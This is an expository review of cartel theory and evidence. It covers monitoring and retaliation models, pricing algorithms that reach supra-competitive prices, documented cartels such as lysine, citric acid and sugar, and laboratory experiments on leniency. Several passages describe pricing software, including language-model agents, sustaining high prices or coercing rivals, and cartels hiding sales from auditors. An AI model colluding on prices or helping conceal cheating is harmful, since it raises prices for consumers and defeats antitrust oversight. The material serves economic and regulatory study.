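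The firms can't sustain collusion by judging each other on a longer run of prices instead of on short snippets, because they still see the early prices. After a few high prices, a firm can overproduce with little risk of failing the review. After a few low prices, it would have to cut back to avoid a price war, but it expects its rival to bear part of that cost. Both possibilities give it a reason to overproduce from the start.

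Paying compensation or taking turns as the monopolist doesn't help either. The price reflects only total output, so firms can't tell from it which of them overproduced, and a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so.

The result holds only in the limit and does not apply to every noisy market. For any fixed period length in the model, firms can get close to full collusion if they are patient enough, because patience makes the threat of punishment harsher and lets them require stronger evidence before punishing. Profits are highest at an intermediate period length. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) studied partners who see only whether a joint project succeeded or failed. With only two possible signals, the partners can't require stronger evidence, so some loss remains however patient they are.

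Whether firms can collude also depends on whether the news they receive is good or bad. Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast their result with a model by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), where information comes in sudden events. If cheating makes these events more likely (bad news), firms can punish when one occurs. Shortening the period makes correct and false alarms rarer in the same proportion, so some collusion survives. If cheating makes the events less likely (good news), firms have to punish when none occurs. In a short period there is usually no event, whether or not anyone has cheated, so collusion fails.

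An agent that can change its price every minute may therefore collude no better than one that does so weekly, depending on whether the agents see prices or only their noisy effects.

### Price wars that punish the wrong firm

*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies markets closer to the one Stigler had in mind, where prices are secret but every firm's sales are known. In its model, customers buy a fixed total number of units, and prices affect only how the firms divide those sales. The paper proves that if every firm is treated alike after any outcome, as in an ordinary price war, no collusion is possible, however patient the firms are.

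Suppose two firms compete for ten customers, each equally likely to buy from either firm when prices are the same. The firms start a price war whenever one of them sells to eight or more customers. If neither firm cheats, the chance of a price war is 10.9%, with each firm equally likely to trigger it. Now firm B cuts its price slightly, so that each customer chooses it with probability 52%. B's chance of selling to eight or more rises from 5.5% to 7.0%, but A's falls from 5.5% to 4.2%, so the total chance of a price war rises only to 11.2%.

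For smaller cuts, the two effects cancel almost exactly. Halving the cut reduces the gain by about half but reduces the added risk to about a quarter, so a small enough cut is always profitable. For such a cut, h is almost equal to f, even though large cuts may be easy to detect. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep cutting its price slightly until prices reach the Nash level. This result weakens gradually as total demand becomes more responsive to price, so when demand responds very little, firms can sustain a price only slightly above Nash.

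Harrington and Skrzypacz also describe a market where cheating is always punished but collusion is still impossible. All customers go to the cheaper firm if prices differ, and choose at random if they don't. The firms start a permanent price war if one of them makes all the sales. With two firms and two customers, cheating always triggers the war, so the hit rate is 100%. But when neither firm cheats, both customers still choose the same firm half the time. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, the firms can't collude, however patient they are. With three customers, the false-alarm rate falls to 25%, and firms with δ = 0.9 can collude.

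The solution is to treat firms with high sales differently from firms with low sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz propose that each firm pay the others a fixed amount for every unit it sells. Suppose two firms each pay the other 0.25 per unit. A firm that takes a customer from its rival pays 0.25 and also loses the 0.25 it would have received, so the sale costs it an extra 0.50. In markets where the Nash price is cost plus a fixed margin, both firms will raise their prices by 0.50. If they sell equal amounts, the payments cancel out and each firm keeps all the revenue from the higher price.

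Firms in this scheme don't have to decide whether a rival cheated. A firm that sells more than its share must make a payment, whether it cut its price or was just lucky. Because a firm could refuse to pay, the scheme still needs a threat of retaliation, which is a permanent return to the Nash price. But everyone can see whether a payment was made, so this part of the scheme works as it does under perfect monitoring.

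### When firms see different things

In Green and Porter's model, all firms watch the same market price, so they always agree on whether a price war has started. Under private monitoring, where each firm sees only its own signal, they may disagree. If two firms each have a 10% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, exactly one of them gets a bad signal in 18% of the periods when neither cheats.

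Suppose A gets the bad signal. In Green and Porter's model, A would join the price war even if it knew B was innocent, because B would be fighting too. Here, B has probably noticed nothing and is still charging the high price. If A starts a price war, B is likely to take it for cheating and retaliate. A might do better not to respond, but if B expects that, B can cheat safely. Better detection alone doesn't solve this problem, because A's response also depends on what it believes B has seen.

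One remedy is for firms to communicate. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, extended their payment scheme to markets where firms don't know each other's prices or sales. The firms report their own sales and make payments based on the reports. Each firm therefore has a reason to underreport, since hiding a sale avoids a payment.

To keep the reports honest, the firms make the cartel more likely to break down when *total* reported sales are low. A firm that hides a sale saves one payment but puts its future collusive profits at slightly greater risk. A firm that reports too many sales also risks ending the cartel, because the reports might add up to more than the market could have bought.

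Under this scheme, the cartel may collapse although nobody lied or cut a price, because truthful reports also add up to a low total when demand really is low. If low demand is too common, the scheme can't sustain collusion. When the Nash price is cost plus a fixed margin and every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, Harrington and Skrzypacz's condition is that the maximum be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum, where n is the number of firms. Two firms can meet this condition for any range of demand that stays above zero. For three firms, the maximum has to be less than three times the minimum, and for four firms, less than twice. The firms must also be patient. Agents that can only set prices couldn't use the scheme, because they can't send reports or payments.

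Firms can sometimes collude without communicating. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) finds that two firms with private signals can sustain the full cartel output with a slightly modified grim trigger if the noise stays within a narrow enough range. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce an agreement even if it observes none of its members' prices, sales or costs. What firms need to detect therefore depends heavily on their other capabilities.

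These models all predict that firms never cheat on the agreement. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, object that members of real cartels apparently do cheat on purpose, and that the others often let it pass even when they detect it. False alarms can explain why price wars start when no firm has cheated, but they can't explain deliberate cheating that doesn't lead to a price war.

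## Can prices stay high with no retaliation at all?

If collusion means high prices that firms have an incentive to maintain, it requires retaliation, because a firm that expects no response to a price cut gains by making one. But prices may stay high without retaliation if firms' software hasn't learned that a price cut would raise profits. This reasoning also assumes that firms set prices simultaneously and choose afresh each time, and firms that use pricing software often do neither.

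### A faster rival

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The two fastest retailers reacted to price changes by the two slowest. The two slowest charged about 30% more than the fastest retailer for the same products.

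A difference in how quickly firms can change their prices can raise prices by itself. In Brown and MacKay's example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 1 and earn 1. Now suppose firm S sets its price once a week and firm F can respond almost immediately. F's most profitable price is always halfway between 1 and S's price, so S knows that F will change its price by half as much as S does. S does best by charging 1.50, and F then charges 1.25.

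S seems to have a reason to cheat, because its best reply to a price of 1.25 is 1.125:

| | S's price | F's price | S's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps to its price | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| S cuts and F stands still | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| S cuts and F responds | 1.125 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

S's price cut loses money once F responds. F can't gain by cheating either, because it is already charging its best price. Both firms earn more than they would at the Nash price (F earns 1.56). S would lose by buying faster software, since equal speeds would bring both prices back to 1.

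F's response makes cheating unprofitable, so it is enforcement in the broad sense, and this pair of firms has collusive capacity. But F may not be *punishing* S. It would charge 1.06 even if it cared nothing about S's future behaviour, because that price earns it the most. Dorner's critical review of the field, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), distinguishes punishment from ordinary competition by whether the price cut loses the firm money in the short run. A cut that loses money makes sense only as part of a long-term plan, whereas any competitor would make a cut that is also its most profitable reply. Brown and MacKay accordingly describe their mechanism as non-collusive.

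It can even make collusion harder. If the two firms formed a cartel and charged 1.50, each would earn 1.50. F earns more than that without a cartel, so the threat of going back to competition wouldn't stop F from cheating.

Prices can go higher when both firms have fast software and neither can change its pricing rule for a while. Suppose each firm's rule is to charge 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.50, the full cartel price. If one firm cut its price to 1.25 and the other stayed at 1.50, the cheater's profit would rise from 1.50 to 1.56. But the rule lowers the rival's price to 1.42, so the cheater earns only 1.46. This response is much milder than that of a firm that cared only about its immediate profit, which would have answered 1.25 with 1.125. The rule deters cheating because it reacts before the cheater can make much money, and because its owner can't abandon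 it.

Brown and MacKay prove that rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so the result alone does not predict high prices. In their simulations, however, firms that experimented with such rules mostly arrived at prices above the Nash level. They estimate that differences in speed raised the five retailers' average prices by 5%, based on a comparison of actual prices with a simulated market in which all five set prices simultaneously.

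A firm that can change its prices faster than its rival can also use that speed to threaten it. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) give the fast firm a pricing rule that it rarely changes. The rule undercuts the rival if the rival charges less than a target price. The rival maximises only its current profit, so it could never take part in an ordinary cartel, but it raises its price because the undercutting would come within the same period. Consumers can end up worse off than under collusion. This strategy uses retaliation, but only one of the two firms needs to be able to retaliate.

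### Programs that learn in step

In the other cases, prices are high because the software's estimate of what a price cut would earn is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two learning programs that can each charge 2 or 0.5. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each program keeps a running estimate of what each price earns and usually charges the price with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks a price at random. After each period, it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged.

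Suppose both programs are charging 2. A program that experiments with 0.5 earns 1.25, so eventually one program's estimate for the low price rises above its estimate for the high one, and it switches. The other program now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. Both then earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price hardly change, because neither program is charging it. Those estimates mostly reflect periods when both programs charged the high price, so they are soon above the estimates for the low price again, and both programs return to 2.

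The programs keep no record of each other's prices, so they can't be following a rule about how to treat a cheater, even though from outside this looks like cheating, retaliation and a return to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect spontaneous coupling, because the two sets of estimates move together although the programs experiment independently.

A rival can profit by undercutting the program occasionally. Suppose the program gives each new profit a weight of 10% in its estimates, has stopped experimenting, and estimates a profit of 1 at the high price and 0.625 at the low price. If the rival undercuts it in every period, the program switches to the low price after five periods. But if the rival undercuts it only in every third period, the estimate for the high price recovers enough between cuts that it never falls below 0.63. The program therefore keeps charging the high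 price of 2 forever, and the rival averages a profit of 1.08 instead of 1. Because cheating is profitable, these high prices aren't collusion by the incentive definition.

The high prices also disappear if each program works out after every period what it would have earned at the other price, given what its rival charged. Both programs then learn to charge 0.5. More experimenting can have the same effect, but the programs may need to do a lot of it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma that Banchio and Mantegazza analyse, they would have to act at random about 70% of the time, whereas researchers usually set this rate at 10% or less.

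### A pattern that the firms create themselves

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) tried to remove every route to collusion, but their two firms still reached cartel prices. The firms don't communicate, care only about current profit and know nothing about each other's software. The Nash price is 0.77 and the cartel price is 1.67. Each firm uses past prices to estimate how its rival's price varies with its own, then charges the price that would be most profitable if the estimate were right. Small random shocks, independent across firms, also affect the prices.

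Usually the estimates show no relationship, and both firms charge about 0.77. Occasionally the shocks push both prices in the same direction several times in a row. Each firm then estimates that its rival follows its price, so it expects to lose fewer customers from a price rise than it did before. Both firms raise their prices, which adds to the evidence that the prices move together and strengthens the estimated relationship. By the time each firm estimates that its rival matches its price changes one for one, both are charging close to 1.67.

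At that point the firms have no reason to go higher, so prices stop climbing. The independent shocks again account for most of the variation, and the apparent relationship fades. One firm cuts its price, the other later undercuts it, and prices drift back to the Nash price until the next coincidence. In the simulations, average profits were about 15% higher than at the Nash price.

When both firms charge 1.67, either firm could earn 41% more that period by cutting its own price to 1.08, and these firms aim only to maximise that period's profit. They don't make the cut because their estimates wrongly imply that the rival would immediately match it. This is a failure to optimise, not collusion in the incentive sense. Still, prices follow the same broad pattern as in Green and Porter's price wars, with spells of cartel pricing that collapse and later resume. Cho and Williams conclude that parallel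 price rises are not evidence of collusion without other support, such as inside information about the algorithms. Their mechanism weakens as the number of firms grows, so it is mainly a concern in markets with very few sellers.

### A learner and a seller that never reacts

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, the two traditional explanations, which fit the two cases above. In their simplest market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, nobody will pay more than 1, and the Nash price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything.

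Suppose the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The learner finds that its best price is 0.50, where it makes the sale half the time and earns 0.25 on average. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay an average of 0.375, far more than the Nash price, although neither seller has threatened the other.

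A better distribution raises the price further. If the random seller never goes below 0.37, and undercuts any higher price *p* with probability 1 − 0.37/*p*, the learner earns 0.37 at any price between 0.37 and 1. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the top of that range slightly more profitable, so the learner settles there. The random seller then undercuts it 63% of the time and also earns 0.37. The average price is about 0.74, roughly three-quarters of the monopoly price.

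In any one round, the random seller could charge just under the learner's price and take the whole market, earning almost 1. But if it did so regularly, the learner would start undercutting it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner satisfies a somewhat stronger no-regret condition, neither seller can gain appreciably in the long run by switching to any other algorithm, so neither is making a mistake.

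This works much like the example of F and S. One seller commits itself, the other responds in its own interest, and that response makes deviating unattractive. The learner would adjust in the same way to any change in the market, so its adjustment is hard to call a punishment, even though it lowers the cheater's later profits. When both sellers use common no-regret algorithms, their prices fall to the competitive level, so the high price depends on the combination of the two sellers' strategies.

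### Should all of this count as collusion?

Harrington's definition of collusion requires rewards and punishments. Only the coercive mechanism meets that definition, and even there only one firm does the disciplining. A looser definition, based on incentives, requires only that a firm would lose by cheating. It includes the fast firm, the pair of pricing rules and the no-regret learner, but not the programs that learn in step or the firms misled by their own data.

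The case for a wider definition of collusion is that customers pay the same price whatever keeps it high. Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because its outcomes are indistinguishable from those of firms that use punishments under imperfect monitoring. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest extending the term to strategies without explicit threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that a regulator may want to limit the harm from high prices even where the law permits tacit collusion.

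One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that different mechanisms need different remedies. A ban on algorithms that threaten their rivals wouldn't address most of these mechanisms. Brown and MacKay suggest barring algorithms from using rivals' prices directly, or regulating how often prices can change, as Austria and Australia have done for petrol. Barring the use of rivals' prices would stop F from following S, but it wouldn't affect a seller that already ignores its rival. It could also make spontaneous coupling harder to fix, because a program may need to know its rival's price to work out what it would have earned at a different price.

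American courts don't have to settle this question, because they look for an agreement between firms rather than a punishment. Dorner quotes a judicial opinion by Stephen Breyer, who thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for firms that merely take each other's likely reactions into account. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) therefore propose direct rules on when and how firms set prices. Schwartz (2026) would leave antitrust law unchanged and impose a duty of care on firms that use pricing algorithms, because algorithms can collude by accident, without any agreement or intent.

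The incentive definition is more useful for measuring what agents can do, because it indicates what would happen if one firm bought better software. A program that correctly calculated the value of a price cut would undercut a partner that was keeping its price high by mistake, and the high price would probably not last. If a cut were unprofitable, the same program would keep its price high.

### What a retaliation score could predict

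A retaliation score can at best predict enforced collusion. It can't predict high prices in general, because agents that can't punish can also charge them. The programs that learn in step do this, and some trained language-model agents also keep prices high without enforcing them.

Even when retaliation enforces collusion, harsher retaliation doesn't necessarily mean higher prices. The rule that charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price sustains the full cartel price, yet it responds to a price cut more gently than an ordinary competitor would. A test that ranked agents by the severity of their retaliation would therefore rank the competitor above the colluding rule. The test would need to measure whether the response leaves the cheater worse off and how quickly it comes. To predict high prices without enforcement, it would also need to measure whether the agents know what a price cut would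 earn.

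## Which components mattered in real cartels and in human experiments?

When an antitrust authority breaks up a cartel, the members' memos and testimony can show how they checked on each other and responded to cheating. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) collects such evidence from about 20 European Commission decisions, mostly on cartels of the 1980s and 1990s. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews case studies of 19 industries and statistical studies of many cartels. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels would much rather invest in monitoring than fight price wars.

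### Detection by counting sales

Most of the cartels in Harrington's sample put more effort into tracking sales than prices. A seller can hide a discount from its rivals, but the extra customers it wins will show up in its sales. Many cartels therefore gave each member a sales quota and had members report their sales to each other, usually monthly or quarterly. An executive connected to a cartel in copper plumbing tubes explained why it fixed market shares instead of prices: "if there was allocation of volumes, prices would follow."

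In 1992 the makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, agreed on a price but not on how to divide the market. The price rose to $0.98 a pound but had fallen back to $0.68 by March 1993. Late that year they agreed on quotas, and the five companies began sending their monthly sales to an executive at one of them, Ajinomoto, who compiled "scorecards" for their quarterly meetings. By Harrington's account, the cartel was highly effective from then on. Because the same firms first failed and then succeeded, this is better evidence that detection matters than a comparison between different cartels would be. But the quotas also settled a dispute over market shares, so better detection may not fully explain the improvement.

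Frequent reports made punishment less necessary. Several cartels exchanged figures every month but settled accounts only at the end of the year, so a member that was overselling had time to slow down. When the American company ADM fell behind its lysine quota, the other producers held back until it caught up.

Monitoring was vulnerable because firms reported their own sales, and a firm over its quota had a reason to understate them. One memo from the lysine cartel describes hiding 3,500 tons from the auditors, and the Korean producer Cheil said it had understated its sales all along. In the cartel for sorbates, which are food preservatives, official Japanese export statistics revealed sales that the Japanese members had left out of their reports. The lysine producers nevertheless acted on the reported figures, so it seems detection didn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

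Some cartels prevented secret undercutting by selling through a joint agency, so that members no longer set their own prices. Seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies used a joint agency, and most of these seven were among the more successful cartels.

### Compensation in the citric acid cartel

The citric acid cartel, which operated from 1991 to 1995, had unusually thorough monitoring procedures. By the seventh of each month, every member reported its tonnage in each region to the office of their trade association's president. The office then phoned back the figures for each firm. ADM, which also belonged to this cartel, told the lysine producers that Swiss accountants audited its citric acid sales every year.

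A member that finished the year over its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a member that had fallen short. According to figures in November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer would have to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. It was reluctant, but the cartel's chairman, an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, said that refusing would undermine the trust the cartel depended on, and the company eventually paid. A Haarmann & Reimer executive later said that the company's compensation had never exceeded 2% of its global sales.

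A purchase like this is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a firm earns 40 on each ton and gains almost 40,000 by selling 1,000 tons too many at a tiny discount. The next year it buys 1,000 tons from a rival at the cartel price and resells them in place of tons it would have made itself, which costs it 40,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss counts for only 36,000 when the firm decides whether to cheat, which is less than the gain.

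Harrington also argues that returning the excess sales is not much of a punishment. He suggests that the purchases mainly compensated the firms that had lost sales, and that the threat of aggressive pricing made members go through with them. The payment scheme that he and Skrzypacz proposed for markets with secret prices has the same structure. As long as everyone pays, a cartel that settles its disputes this way doesn't need a price war or a way to end one.

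Competition from Chinese producers damaged the citric acid cartel most. The cartel's share of world output fell from 70% to 52% between 1992 and 1994, and its members increasingly accused each other of cheating. They agreed to fight a price war against the Chinese suppliers and divided up the customers they wanted to win back, but this didn't save the cartel. Good detection and a working system of penalties had made members stick to the agreement, but couldn't keep other firms out of the market.

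### Many threats, few price wars

Members of many of these cartels threatened to cut prices if others cheated, but Harrington cautions that it would take price data to find out whether they ever carried out the threat. The usual first response was milder. In the copper tube cartel, for example, a producer that made an offer to another member's customer got an immediate phone call asking for an explanation.

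Firms usually aimed their threats at a particular rival. Suppliers of industrial gases kept lists of the customers they had lost to each competitor, which could help them choose whom to retaliate against. One supplier called this policy the "balance of terror" in its documents. When the Korean firm Sewon demanded a rise in its lysine quota from 37,000 to 50,000 tons, ADM threatened to sell five times as much in Korea and to push the American price down to $1.30 a kilogram, when Sewon's target was $2.20.

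In the cases that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, members of the bromine cartel usually negotiated a payment from the firm that broke the agreement. American steelmakers in the 1930s responded to unexpected falls in demand with brief, shallow price cuts. American brewers had price wars in each of the three years they tried to collude, but Levenstein and Suslow count their attempt as a failure. They conclude that a price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of a successful cartel.

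In one set of cartel case studies, cheating ended fewer than 10% of cartel episodes. Disputes over how to share the market ended about a quarter, and entry by new competitors ended more than a third. In statistical studies, internal trouble accounts for a larger share of breakdowns, from 24% to 59%, but this category includes disagreements as well as cheating.

Cheating would be rare if detection and retaliation worked well, so the low figure for cheating doesn't show that they were unimportant. Comparing cartels that differ in detection and retaliation would be more informative. Suslow (2005) found that cartels with penalties for their own members lasted longer, and Dick (1996) found that those with a single sales agent were less likely to fail. However, firms don't choose their arrangements at random. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a standardised product and steady demand might make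 elaborate arrangements easier to set up and collusion easier to sustain.

### Price wars on the railways

The best-known test of whether price wars hold a cartel together uses data from the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that carried grain between Chicago and New York from 1880 to 1886. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) analysed weekly data to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the cartel's price movements. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition, as firms do in the Green–Porter model.

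Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared the Green–Porter model with Rotemberg and Saloner's (1986) theory that price wars are more likely during booms, because undercutting is more tempting when there is more business to win. He also looked for signs of secret price cuts. His estimates gave some support to the Green–Porter model.

A cartel that repeatedly collapsed and restarted could also switch between high and low prices, so this pattern doesn't prove that the price wars deterred cheating. MacAvoy (1965) argued that the railway cartels of the period failed because they couldn't prevent cheating. Levenstein and Suslow say that later researchers studying the committee have overlooked this view.

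Other studies attribute the breakdowns to the railways' circumstances. *The JEC Revisited* calls the committee at best partially successful and suggests that its members' heavy debts made the agreement less stable. A cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) found that instability followed mistaken expectations about grain prices in New York. This explanation is closer to the Green–Porter model, where firms can't tell weak demand from cheating. None of this evidence can separate the effect of retaliation from the effect of returning to cooperation, because the committee's record combines the two.

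### Sugar refiners who let cheating pass

Fourteen firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, in December 1927. The vice president of one refinery took more than 500 pages of candid notes on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used these notes in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* to study how the refiners responded to cheating.

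The refiners already matched every public price cut, often within minutes. By long-standing practice, a cut took effect immediately and an increase only after a day, so buyers could wait to see whether other refiners would match a cut. A refiner could therefore win customers only by offering a secret discount.

The Institute never fixed prices or set quotas. Its rules were meant to make price cuts easier to detect, as Genesove and Mullin explain in a companion paper, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*. For example, members had to report the details of every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could disguise a discount by invoicing good sugar as water-damaged. The rules also banned quantity discounts and limited how long buyers could take to collect their sugar.

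When refiners suspected cheating, they investigated before they retaliated. Accused firms could defend themselves at the Institute's meetings, and some were innocent. In one case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner dealing with a forbidden broker, but the invoice only reflected how the refiner kept its books. Firms in the Green–Porter model have no such procedure.

Even proven cheating usually went unpunished. The cheating refiner would confess, make an excuse or blame its broker, and then stop. If a refiner kept cheating or cheated openly, the others generally did the same. When one refiner lowered its rail freight charge, for example, the others lowered theirs to the same level and left their other terms unchanged. Members threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in the South, where several refiners were breaking many rules at once.

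Refiners showed this restraint partly because they sold through brokers, who earned a commission on every sale. A refiner couldn't easily tell its brokers to follow the rules one day, ignore them the next and then follow them again.

Despite this leniency, the refiners' margins rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, and the margin as a share of the price more than doubled. On Genesove and Mullin's preferred benchmark, it reached about three-quarters of the monopoly level. The refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas firms in the Green–Porter model accept punishing the innocent to prevent cheating. Bernheim and Madsen said the standard models leave out behaviour like the refiners'.

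The refiners forgave mostly by choosing not to punish, and good detection probably helped make that safe. If they could tell whether a lapse was isolated or part of a pattern, they could overlook isolated lapses and still respond to repeated ones. An equally lenient cartel with worse information might not have lasted.

### Which cartels leave records

Antitrust authorities found and prosecuted the cartels in Harrington's sample, and he warns that these may have been the less effective ones. His sources also give mostly the prosecution's side. Historians' case studies may instead be biased toward successful cartels, which Levenstein and Suslow note are more likely to leave records and attract researchers. The railway cartel was legal, so the study of it doesn't depend on prosecutors' choices, but it is only one case.

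A more basic difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. If almost every documented cartel monitored its members and threatened cheaters, we can't tell from the documents what would have happened to a cartel that did neither. Firms that kept prices high just by watching each other's public prices would leave no minutes or sales reports for investigators to find.

The documented cartels could also talk, audit each other and make payments. Harrington reasons that firms kept meeting despite the legal risk because meeting earned them more profit than they could make without communicating. Cartels that settled disputes by phone or through buy-backs may have needed less retaliation than firms that can only set prices.

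### When moves go wrong by accident

An experimenter can change how well players observe each other without changing the payoffs. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

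In the main versions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended, so they could see every defection but could not be sure whether it was deliberate. A partner who meant to defect was seven times as likely to be seen defecting as one who meant to cooperate.

Grim trigger does very badly at this error rate. Even if both players always try to cooperate, at least one of them will defect by accident in 23% of rounds. Two grim-trigger players would have their first accidental defection in about the fourth round on average, and would then defect for the rest of the game.

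The experiment measured both kinds of forgiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leniency" for continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and "forgiveness" only for returning to cooperation after a punishment. With the largest benefit from cooperation, people behaved as follows in their last four games:

| | No errors | Errors in 1 of 16 moves | Errors in 1 of 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
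| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Declined to punish a first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were more forgiving in both senses when moves could go wrong, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. They were somewhat less forgiving at the higher error rate, which surprised the researchers.

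To see which strategies paid, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many people used each one, then simulated how well each would do against that mix. With the largest benefit and errors in 1 of 8 moves, the average scores per game were:

- 29.7 for tit-for-two-tats
- 29.0 for tit-for-tat
- 24.0 for grim trigger
- 21.0 for always defecting.

Always defecting scored highest when the benefit of cooperation was smallest, where theory predicts no cooperation. Leniency raised scores only when both players had enough reason in the game to cooperate.

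Hardly anyone tried to exploit tit-for-two-tats the way TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament. In the version with the largest benefit, the best exploitative strategy in the simulations would have beaten it by only 0.2%. Leniency therefore succeeded partly because of who else was playing, and a more determined exploiter might have reduced its payoff.

Fudenberg and colleagues varied the error rate and the benefit from cooperation, and let people choose how to punish and forgive. The experiment therefore shows that errors make people more lenient, but not whether making people more lenient would increase cooperation. The simulated scores are the closest test of that.

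The results also suggest that people's leniency varies with the conditions of the game. Fudenberg and colleagues applied the same analysis to several experiments without errors and estimated that lenient strategies made up only 13% of play, compared with 57% in games with errors. The experiments differed in other ways too, but someone's leniency in an error-free game could be a poor guide to how they would act when errors happen.

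### Seeing a signal instead of a move

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) came closer to the Green–Porter model by hiding the partner's move altogether. As Fudenberg and colleagues describe the experiment, both players saw a single number that depended on their moves and on chance. The number had the same distribution whichever player defected, so players could not use it to tell who had cheated, and nobody could play tit-for-tat. People earned less as the experimenters made the number noisier.

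Most people seemed to use a trigger strategy based only on the latest signal, whereas many people in the experiment with reversed moves looked back two or three rounds. The difference in signals may explain this. In the experiment with reversed moves, a defection either appeared on the screen or didn't, so players who wanted stronger evidence had to wait for another one. When the signal was a number that could take many values, players could require stronger evidence in a single round by reacting only to very bad signals. If so, people were lenient in both experiments, but those who saw a number were lenient in where they set the threshold.

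*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect monitoring with noisy public signals and noisy private signals, keeping the payoffs the same. People cooperated in all three conditions. With noisy signals, they used more lenient and more complex strategies, which limited the damage from the noise.

The result for private signals favors would-be colluders. Leniency may help when signals are private, because a player who waits for more evidence retaliates less often, which gives the partner fewer chances to mistake retaliation for cheating.

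### Punishment aimed at one firm

These experiments varied detection and let players choose how to retaliate. Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among Many Firms*, instead varied the kind of retaliation available. In an ordinary market with several sellers, a firm that responds to a cheat by expanding output or cutting its price also hurts the firms that kept to the agreement. Roux and Thöni compared laboratory markets like this with markets where participants could punish a particular competitor. Targeted punishment helped participants collude, even in markets with more firms than usually manage to collude in the laboratory.

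This fits the cartel evidence, where gas suppliers and lysine producers singled out the rival they wanted to discipline. But firms can target a punishment only if they know who cheated. With two firms, the victim of a price cut knows who is responsible, so a two-player game can't test the ability to identify a cheater.

### Do individual traits predict cooperation?

A game test would be most useful if it measured a trait that predicted how well a player could collude elsewhere. Generosity might be such a trait. After the games with reversed moves, Fudenberg and colleagues asked each person to divide money with a stranger who had no say. In the versions where cooperation could be sustained, the amount people gave didn't predict how much they cooperated or whether they held off retaliating after a first defection, and it had no consistent relationship with returning to cooperation after a punishment.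 The researchers concluded that people forgave mainly for strategic reasons.

A group's overall behaviour can also be a poor guide to its members' strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010) in which groups of four played prisoner's dilemmas with randomly changing partners. The groups as a whole seemed to play grim trigger, but there was little evidence that individuals followed that strategy.

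Intelligence predicts cooperation better than personality does. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games within their group. The higher-scoring groups eventually cooperated considerably more in games where players had to give up an immediate gain to protect later ones, partly because people in the lower-scoring groups made more errors in carrying out their strategies. Personality traits such as agreeableness had only temporary effects.

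This kind of consistency is separate from detection, retaliation and forgiveness, but it affects all three. A player that sometimes defects by mistake gives its partner the same problem as the computer that reversed people's moves. The partner has to choose between punishing accidents and letting real cheating go.

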